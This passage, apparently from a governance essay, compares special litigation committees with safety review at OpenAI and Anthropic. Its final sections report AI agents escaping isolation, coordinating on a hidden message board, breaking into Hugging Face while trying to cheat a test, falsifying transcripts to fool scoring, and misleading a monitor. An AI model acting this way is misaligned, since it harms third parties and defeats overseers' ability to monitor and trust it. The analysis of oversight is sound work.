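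An early ruling also has a drawback, which the law firm's account omits. In the Oracle and Coinbase cases, stockholders learned more about committee members' ties through discovery after the committee had reported. A judge who had ruled on Rajaram at the start could not have known about the emails Rajaram would send during the investigation. Texas allows for new facts, but the stockholder has to find them and may struggle to get documents on a question the court has already answered.

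A lab could get most of the benefit at less risk if outsiders approved its reviewers before anyone complained, when nobody yet knows whom they will investigate. The reviewers would have to report any new ties, and a complainant could still object to a reviewer once the accused were known. Even 75 days would be too long to spend choosing the committee for an urgent complaint about a running model.

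### The argument from structural bias

In all these rulings, the courts looked for a tie between a particular member and a particular defendant. Many legal scholars have worried about a more general problem they call structural bias, which is that directors may favour other directors even when no such tie exists.

Directors may sympathize with an accused colleague, the "there but for the grace of God" feeling that worried the judges in *Zapata*. The accused, or colleagues who must go on working with them, also choose who will judge the claim, and they are unlikely to choose someone inclined to sue directors. At Oracle, Lucas and Boskin had recruited both professors to the board, and at El Pollo Loco, Kehler had recruited Lynton and Floyd. Because of this danger, the Iowa Supreme Court refused in 1983 to defer at all to committees appointed by accused directors.

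Committees may often recommend dismissal because many derivative claims are weak, rather than because members favor their colleagues. Members who gain nothing from the result may still care about their consciences and reputations. *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees* (Myers, 2009) cites scholars who call such motives "low-powered" but rely on them in many parts of company law. Seitz, a Delaware judge, quotes an earlier opinion that it would be "a strained and artificial rule" to require directors to be strangers to one another.

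The replies answer the point about sympathy better than the point about selection. A fair-minded person can put sympathy aside, and a judge can look for signs that they failed to. But if a board picked the most forgiving of several suitable candidates, that person could be honest, have no ties for a court to find, and still give the accused what they wanted.

*Information and Deterrence in Shareholder Derivative Litigation* presents a mathematical model of these suits in which even an unbiased committee, one that knows more than the court about whether a suit has merit, can make the company worth less by dismissing it. Before anything goes wrong, a company benefits if its managers expect it to sue aggressively, because that expectation deters misconduct. Afterwards, dropping a particular suit may save money, but a committee that decides each case in isolation, however sensibly, makes the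 threat less believable. The same could happen at a lab. If reviewers always concluded, reasonably enough, that withdrawing a popular model would now cost too much, executives would learn that they could release a model first and justify the decision later.

### What committees have decided

For years, most scholars believed that committees always sided with the accused. Their main evidence came from the law professor James Cox, who reviewed published court decisions. In 1982 he found that all but one of about twenty committees had opposed the suit. By 1988 he had counted 44 such decisions, and only one committee had recommended pursuing the claim.

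Published decisions are a poor sample, however, because they mostly record disputes. If a committee agrees a settlement that everyone accepts, a judge has little reason to write an opinion about it. Myers therefore searched companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission and found 106 committees, including many that had never appeared in a published case. Krishnan, Davidoff Solomon and Thomas, in *An Empirical Study of Special Litigation Committees* (2020), later assembled a larger sample from public records. They reached a less favourable verdict:

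| | Myers | Krishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Committees** | 106, of which 97 had a known decision | 384 |
| **Period** | 1993–2006 | 1990–2015 |
| **Committee sought dismissal** | 60% of known decisions | 43% of all cases, or 73% of those with a report |
| **Committee chose to settle or pursue** | 40% (30% settle, 10% pursue) | 12% of all cases, or 20% of those with a report |
| **How the suits ended** | 70% settled, 20% dismissed | 40% settled, 46% dismissed |

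Some of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Myers classed a decision as a settlement if the committee settled any claim with any defendant and pursued none, even if it dropped all the others. When a filing showed only that a suit had settled while a committee was in charge, he generally inferred that the committee had decided to settle. Krishnan and colleagues counted what committees recommended in their reports, and 40% of their cases had no report. But these differences don't obviously explain why so many more of Myers's suits ended in settlement, so the two samples probably contained different kinds of cases.

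Myers's figures rule out the old belief that committees never act against their colleagues. All ten committees that chose to pursue claims won a judgment or a settlement on at least some of them. The median recovery was 0.75% of the company's value when committees pursued claims, 0.25% when they settled, and zero in suits that settled after the committee had tried to end them. Committees may therefore have been good at telling strong claims from weak ones. But Myers acknowledges that the pattern could also arise because a claim loses most of its bargaining value once a committee opposes it, however strong it was.

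Krishnan and colleagues see bias in a different comparison, between what committees recommended and how the suits ended. Parties settled 40% of the suits in their sample, for an average of $24.5 million and a median of about $6 million, but committees had recommended settling or suing in only 12%. The study, as quoted by Weidner (2022), found that committees and their lawyers "appear to underestimate the likelihood that cases will settle". The gap is suggestive, but companies also settle weak suits to save the cost of fighting them, so a committee that called a claim worthless could have been right even if the company later paid to settle it.

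Their comparison between states is more persuasive. In the states where judges examine committees least, committees were more likely to recommend dismissal, courts were more likely to dismiss, and large settlements were rarer. Delaware had the lowest rates of both recommended and actual dismissals. If committees based their recommendations only on the merits, it is hard to see why the standard of review would affect them so much.

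That conclusion requires assuming that committees in different states receive similar claims. Krishnan and colleagues make this assumption after adjusting for the type of claim and the year. But they also suggest that defence lawyers prefer to use committees outside Delaware, where the lawyers have a better chance of winning. Lawyers who choose states this carefully may also be selective about which cases they send to committees, so the claims may differ between states.

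In Myers's data, courts ruled on 32 committee requests to end a suit. They granted 20 in full and two in part and refused ten, nearly a third, so a committee could not assume that a court would approve its request.

Neither study shows how many claims the committees should have dismissed. That would require judging each claim's merits independently of the committee's decision and any settlement that followed. A 60% dismissal rate would be lenient to the defendants if most of the claims had merit, but harsh if almost none did. The studies also don't show how the same suits would have ended without a committee. The later sample ends in 2015, so neither study includes Baker Hughes, Carvana or Coinbase.

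The outcome of a case is not a reliable test of a committee's impartiality either. Oracle's first committee had doubtful independence, yet the court later agreed with most of its reasoning. The second committee handed the NetSuite claim back to the stockholders. This was so unusual that the judge, Glasscock, called the case's route "improbable". *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Ruling* (Reynolds, 2025) reports that Ellison won that case too. The committee was not necessarily wrong to hand the claim back, since a claim can deserve a trial and still fail.

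A lab that published its dismissal rate for safety complaints would face the same difficulty. Outsiders could learn more if the lab gave a random sample of the dismissed complaints to a second group of reviewers who were chosen by someone else and did not know the first group's decisions.

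## Who controls safety review at frontier AI labs?

Judges decide whether the members of a special litigation committee are independent enough. At an AI lab, the people who review safety decisions get their positions and powers from the lab's charter, contracts and safety framework. A complainant would want to know who prepares the risk assessment, who approves a release, who can overrule that approval, who appoints the reviewers and who hears complaints. OpenAI has disclosed a good deal about this, partly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded commitments before they let it restructure.

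### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI's main safety framework is the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023 and updated in April 2025. Under it, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, and the group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designate makes the final decision on release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). An engineer who complained about a release would therefore be challenging a decision that Altman or a designate had made on the advice of a panel the company's leaders had chosen.

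The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can now overrule that decision. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation has no stockholders, so its existing directors choose new directors.

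The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit, while the PBC's directors must also consider stockholders. The nine people who sit on both boards owe both sets of duties.

### What California obtained

In a memorandum signed with OpenAI in October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) secured several terms on who controls safety:

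- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
- A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the SSC an "effective approval right" over what the PBC does about safety and security.
- The SSC can require safeguards, or halt a release altogether, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
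- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the PBC, but may attend all its board and committee meetings and must receive the information its directors get.
- Within a year, at least one more of the Foundation's directors had to be someone who did not sit on the PBC's board.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely matching commitments.

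The rule that directors consider only the mission departs furthest from ordinary company law. Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have to balance stockholders' returns against other interests, but OpenAI's charter excludes those returns from safety decisions. Delaware's statute lets a charter limit the board's discretion in this way. A director who voted to release a dangerous model to avoid losing revenue would violate the charter.

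It would be hard to catch a director breaking this rule. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely argue that a delay would let a less careful lab take the lead, or that revenue from the new model would pay for safety research. Either argument turns a commercial reason into a mission reason. The rule would still help someone investigating a complaint, because minutes showing that directors discussed only lost sales would be evidence of a breach.

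The terms also depend on what counts as a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of OpenAI's critics, points out that the company has not explained how it interprets the phrase or published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. Suppose OpenAI wants to train a cheaper model whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor. The SSC can block this if it is a safety decision, but if OpenAI may treat it as an engineering decision about cost, the committee might not see it until the model is ready for release.

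A complainant also has to work out which framework OpenAI must follow, because it has two. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. The framework mainly covers models released to the public. It covers models used inside the company only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight. Not For Private Gain reads the new framework as omitting several parts of the older one, including a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical capability and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. Not For Private Gain also says that SB 53's penalties apply to breaches of the newer framework. If so, California cannot enforce the older framework, which gives the internal reviewers their job.

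### How the SSC has used its powers

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Nobody had pushed back, he said.

This is good evidence that the SSC can affect when OpenAI releases a model. It is harder to say how strict the committee is, since OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Two formal requests could mean that OpenAI usually brings the committee models that are ready for release, or that its members seldom object. The testimony also doesn't show what would happen if Altman refused to wait.

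In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors behind the firing then left the board. A later review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, but the episode is still relevant to safety review. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make the removal last, and any member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee who considers stopping an important release will know that.

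The committee also seems to have little staff support. All its members are part-time directors. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only that March, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

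Under the California agreement, the PBC must give the nonprofit Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable. This right is valuable in an ordinary review, because the PBC's engineers know the models best. It would work badly for a complaint about the PBC's executives, because the engineers helping the committee would work for the people under investigation. An SLC, by contrast, hires its own lawyers. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel.

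OpenAI has since added more checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI can now also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about the risks.

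These changes could help a complainant. A safety case written before the release would give an engineer a specific argument to dispute, so they wouldn't have to reconstruct the company's reasoning afterwards. And if OpenAI can stop a model's output in under a minute, the delay in handling an urgent complaint would come mainly from deciding whether to give the order. But the new reviews still take place before a model moves to its next stage, so they don't by themselves give anyone a way to reopen a decision.

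### The second outside director

On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation named Paul Christiano as the second director who would not sit on the PBC's board. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advises the US government on testing frontier models. He also joined the SSC and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

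*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the "bare minimum", since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. That count is accurate, but the makeup of the much smaller SSC also matters. After the changes of September 2024, Kolter's colleagues on the committee were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who all sit on the PBC's board. If those three still make up the rest of the committee, Christiano's arrival raised the share of members with no seat on the PBC's board from one in four to two in five.

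### Anthropic's trust

Under the version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force during 2025, staff reported on what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked. The chief executive and an executive called the responsible scaling officer then decided together whether the safeguards were sufficient and whether to deploy. Before deploying, they had to share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), but neither body had to approve. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026, so the details may now differ.

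Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls these shares the company's main innovation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its rules are meant to keep the trustees from having a financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic, Neil Buddy Shah chairs the Trust, and its more recent trustees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs.

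Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. Under its prospectus, the Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes, so they can elect the other three. Two of the directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister, so Strine's example of the two brothers is realistic here.

Under Delaware law, a stockholder who wants to sue Anthropic's chief executive without first making a demand would have to disqualify at least half of the seven-member board, which means four directors. Even if all three directors elected by ordinary stockholders were conflicted, the stockholder would still need to disqualify one of the Trust's four. This makes a futility claim harder to win, with good reason, because the founders did not elect those four directors and cannot remove them.

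The Trust has much less direct control over models than OpenAI's SSC, which can halt a release. The Trust selects directors and advises the board and the company's leaders. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they could say so, and if the board ignored them, they could replace up to four directors and hope that the new majority would order the chief executive to withdraw the model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, had seen nothing in Anthropic's documents that explicitly required such a decision to go to the board.

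Frazier also calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier thinks this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The trustees have since elected their own successors, so the founders' influence over who serves should fade, though people often choose successors who think as they do.

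Staff could report suspected breaches of the 2025 policy anonymously to the responsible scaling officer. The policy also called for a way to send reports about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. That exception would cover most disputes about a release, since the officer would have helped to approve it. But the policy made no similar exception for reports about the chief executive, and it did not specify which directors should receive a report. On a board that includes both Amodeis, the choice of directors could decide whether a complaint got a fair hearing.

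### Companies that founders control

Founders control most of the shareholder votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, at Meta, and at SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of Grok). Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta, and Elon Musk has long held a majority at SpaceX.

Google and Meta both published frameworks in February 2025 that kept safety decisions inside the company. Under Google's framework, internal councils would approve the response when a model reached a dangerous capability level. At Meta, research and product teams assessed the risks and senior leaders decided. Both companies may have changed these roles since. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* devotes a section to Musk's conflicts of interest at xAI and also discusses requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee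 on security and safety.

Such a committee would be weaker at these companies than at Anthropic, because a director who delayed an important model against the founder's wishes could lose their seat at the next election. Anthropic's founders also have a majority of the ordinary votes, but they can't use it to remove the four directors the Trust elects. Delaware courts don't usually find that directors lack independence just because a founder controls elections, so a stockholder at Alphabet or Meta would need evidence about each director. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a stockholder has to make a demand in every case.

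### The arrangements side by side

The entries for Anthropic's policy and for Google and Meta's frameworks describe the 2025 versions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Meta and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prepares the risk assessment** | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Staff | Staff at Google and Meta |
| **Approves release** | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Internal councils at Google, senior leaders at Meta |
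| **Can overrule** | SSC, or the PBC's board | Board; the LTBT only by replacing directors | Board, which the founders can largely replace |
| **Appoints the reviewers** | Leadership appoints the advisory group; the Foundation's board appoints the SSC | Trustees elect new trustees; the LTBT elects four of seven directors | Company management, under a board that the founders' votes elect |
| **Hears a staff complaint** | Internal reporting channel | Responsible scaling officer, or directors if it concerns that officer | Internal reporting channel |

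For the large developers it covers, SB 53's internal reporting channel sets a common minimum.

### Could these bodies judge a complaint?

Suppose an OpenAI engineer complains that Altman released a model whose test results had crossed a threshold, and suppose the SSC had reviewed and approved the release. The committee has the power to stop the model, but its members would be judging their own decision as well as Altman's. Under the rule suggested earlier for labs, anyone who approved the disputed decision is conflicted, so the whole committee, including Kolter and Christiano, would have to step aside.

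The SSC's right to approve releases makes it a strong reviewer beforehand but a poor judge of later complaints, because it would be reviewing its own decision. A Delaware court would be more forgiving, as one was in the Carvana case, where both committee members had approved the stock sale. But those two directors were only deciding whether to sue the Garcias, whereas a safety complaint would require the SSC to decide whether the release itself was a mistake.

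The problem disappears if the engineer alleges that executives hid the test results from the SSC, or released the model without asking it. The committee would then have no decision of its own to defend and every reason to find out what happened. It might also be a natural judge of complaints about models in research or internal use, provided it had not already reviewed them. (It isn't public whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier containment failures that led up to the Hugging Face hack.)

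The directors' outside interests are the next difficulty. Not For Private Gain list commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the PBC's nine directors:

- Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
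- David Vélez and Robin Vince run Nubank and BNY, both of which are customers.

A Delaware court probably would not excuse demand, even though the board appears to have the five conflicted directors out of nine that a stockholder pleading futility would need. The stockholder would have to show that OpenAI's dealings with each director's company mattered to that company, as with Netflix's advertising purchases from Facebook. Nubank and BNY could presumably find another AI supplier. Sierra and Quora are harder cases, because they build products on AI models and may depend more on OpenAI's terms. D'Angelo also had a personal stake in Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

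The California agreement requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but it lets the board decide who qualifies. Taylor, Vélez and the other directors therefore help decide whether their own ties disqualify them. An SLC has to persuade a judge that its members are independent, which Coinbase's committee failed to do.

Kolter and Christiano look better by this standard, since neither sits on the PBC's board, though Christiano led a research team at OpenAI until 2021. The Foundation they serve raises a harder question. It owned 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Almost all the money it can give away depends on the company whose models the SSC may have to stop. The Oracle professors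 were in a slightly similar position because the defendants had given money to their university. It helps that SSC members may consider only the mission, but the Foundation's grants serve the same mission, so the rule doesn't entirely remove the temptation to protect the stake's value.

Christiano's well-known opinions about AI risk should not be disqualifying, though an accused executive might call them prejudgment. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. These opinions are closer to a general outlook, and the statement expressly avoids endorsing or criticising OpenAI's own practices. But if Christiano had already said publicly that a particular model was too dangerous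 to release, a complaint about that model should go to someone else.

Anthropic's trustees would avoid several of these conflicts. They have no financial interest in the company, they aren't directors, and under the 2025 policy they learned of a release without having to approve it. If the complaint concerned the chief executive, they would probably be the most independent people connected with any of these labs. They would be less independent if it concerned a director they had elected, because they would be defending their own choice. The Trust's main job is choosing directors, however, and its five trustees, who also give advice, would need investigators and access to records to settle a dispute about test results.

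Former employees have already tried to use OpenAI's bodies in this way. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. Their complaint was about how the company treats its safety staff, not about a particular model, but they sent it to these bodies because the bodies are responsible for safety.

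The three recipients of such a letter are not equally able to deal with it. The Safety Advisory Group's members work for the company that did the firing. The SSC has more distance and could probably investigate under its general oversight of safety practices. But the California agreement does not require it to investigate, to exclude members with ties to the subjects of the complaint, or to answer the writers.

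## What happened when AI labs investigated themselves?

OpenAI's committees don't have to investigate a complaint like the one from its former safety staff. But labs have investigated their own conduct several times, usually after something went wrong publicly. OpenAI hired a law firm to review the 2023 firing of Sam Altman. In the summer of 2026, it investigated its models' attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic investigated break-ins by its own models. None of these inquiries had to satisfy a judge, so they show how much a lab will examine and disclose when no court can make it do more.

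### The review of Altman's firing

When Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, OpenAI formed a new board of three. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* names two newcomers, former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers. The third member, Adam D'Angelo, was the only director left from the board that had fired Altman. On 8 December, a special committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened, and the two new directors oversaw the firm's work.

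Neither newcomer had taken part in the firing. But both had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and Taylor's start-up, Sierra, relied partly on OpenAI's technology. The committee also had to recommend whether to endorse Altman's rehiring, which OpenAI could hardly reverse. After a staff revolt, the company had agreed to rehire him 17 days before it hired WilmerHale.

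OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion in removing Altman, but had done so in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. It attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared full confidence in Altman, who rejoined the board. It also created an anonymous hotline for staff and strengthened OpenAI's conflict of interest policy.

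The old board had accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it. The summary leaves out whether this was true, which is what a complainant would most want to know. WilmerHale concluded only that the accusation accurately described the directors' reasons for removing him. Its finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal settles little, since a board may replace a chief executive for far less.

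OpenAI has not published a full report of WilmerHale's inquiry, and there may not be one. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that the inquiry produced no written report. WilmerHale briefed the special committee several times. If it gave its findings only orally, directors who joined later had no report to check them against.

The review compares well with a special litigation committee on evidence and speed, but badly on almost everything that would let an outsider check it:

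| | WilmerHale review | Special litigation committee |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseen by** | New directors, who joined in the settlement over Altman's return | Directors who must prove their independence in court |
| **Power** | To recommend a course to the full board | The board's full power over the claim |
| **Evidence** | Over 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews | At Carvana, 18,000 documents and 16 interviews |
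| **Time to investigate** | Three months | Seven to ten months at Carvana, Baker Hughes and Coinbase |
| **Written findings** | A published summary | A report, 170 pages long at Carvana |
| **Who can challenge it** | Nobody had a right to | The stockholder, who can obtain documents and question members |

Some of this is unfair to OpenAI because it was not asking a court to dismiss a claim, so it had no legal reason to prove anything. But it did want other people to rely on the investigation's result, and that became a problem in 2026.

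### What the Musk trial added

Elon Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the company's nonprofit purpose. Before the trial, Musk's lawyers asked the judge to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury, and argued that OpenAI planned to present a one-sided summary of them, as PYMNTS reported. (Musk owns a competing lab, so the lawyers were hardly neutral critics.)

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely agreed. Witnesses could testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She wrote that letting OpenAI "bolster its position" in that way would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself".

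The judge ruled on evidentiary grounds and did not find that WilmerHale had done poor work. She also excluded the conclusions of the California and Delaware attorneys general, partly because nobody from either office would be available for cross-examination. By contrast, a Delaware court reviewing an SLC holds something very close to the mini-trial that Gonzalez Rogers wanted to avoid. That process is slow and expensive, but it can give someone who didn't choose the investigators a reason to trust the committee's conclusions.

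The trial also put some of the old board's complaints on the public record, under oath. Former directors criticised Altman's honesty and integrity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). One of them, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied dishonest behaviour. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

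That testimony is compatible with WilmerHale's finding that the directors were not acting on a concern about product safety, but it makes the finding less reassuring. A board relies on the chief executive for much of what it knows about a model's dangers, so directors who stop trusting the chief executive have a safety problem even if no particular model worries them.

The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about OpenAI's alleged promises to Musk, so the result doesn't show whether the old board was right about Altman.

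### Eight weeks of warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, acting on their own over many steps, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

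OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates of a series of warnings:

- **26 May.** Agents in training reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised internet access and an agent using an improvised message board.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
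- **5 July.** After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut out the agents, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- **11–13 July.** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **19–21 July.** OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity. OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day.

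On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part in the attack and said that its own security team had discovered the activity. This was true, but the team discovered it three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and nearly eight weeks after some OpenAI staff had noticed agents getting online. The announcement mentioned none of the earlier warnings.

Other companies wanted to know more. At a press event two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the attack because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day, OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and oversight from the nonprofit's SSC, and promised a technical report. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive,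 Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

The August report was much more candid. OpenAI volunteered the 27 June advice, probably the report's most damaging fact, and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had delayed its largest training runs and locked away the research model mainly responsible.

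The August report explains what the models did far better than what people decided. OpenAI says the leaders of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other. The report's account of these events does not explain why the on-call staff thought the June test could continue, whom they consulted, or whether anyone considered the downsides of stopping. OpenAI left its handling of such warnings to a separate review, which was still going on when it published the report. Anyone with a safety complaint would want that review most, because such complaints are about people's decisions.

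The SSC's role is also unclear. OpenAI said in July that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls, but in September Not For Private Gain still could not tell what the committee's members had known before the attack. If they knew about the warnings and let the tests continue, they were overseeing an inquiry into their own judgment.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. It also let in researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, three of whom spent a total of six days at its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board during the period studied and about 700 had joined the attack.

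The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and had good evidence, including more than a thousand complete transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But some agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries. Investigators of human executives seldom have to deal with this problem on this scale. The falsification seemed intended to fool the test's automated scoring, not people, but anyone who relies on a model's records as evidence now has to check for it.

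OpenAI set narrow terms for the work. The researchers could study the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, apart from a general description of the terms. It also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

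Wijk and colleagues disclosed all this and stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That statement is valuable because they had kept the right to tell readers if it were false. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI, not the researchers, for the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that US air crash investigators get.

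The bigger limitation is probably the investigation's scope. The researchers could have been independent and still not have asked why OpenAI's staff let the test continue. That would be like letting a special litigation committee examine how a faulty product failed but not who approved it.

The inquiry may also have missed something. In late August two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, discovered two months of suspected agent activity on a public wiki, according to TNW. They had no access to OpenAI's systems, and the evidence linking the activity to OpenAI is circumstantial. Their discovery is one reason to let someone other than the company decide what an inquiry examines.

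### Anthropic changes its mind

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it stopped its cybersecurity tests and began a review. A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

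In July Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, largely because Claude kept referring to the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, after its researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that the models had dismissed strong signs that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued the task. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

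An SLC would make a similar mistake if it cleared an executive mainly because the executive claimed to have meant no harm. Anthropic deserves credit for finding the error and publishing it, even though the new explanation was worse for the company. It also released the full transcript of the case that worried it most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, so anyone can check that part of the assessment.

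Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set, which it noticed in August while gathering material for METR. It then found a fourth break-in, from January, and widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, more than any human team could read. The wider search found all four known cases again, but Anthropic was using its own model to look for misconduct by its own models. In separate tests, one type of automated monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

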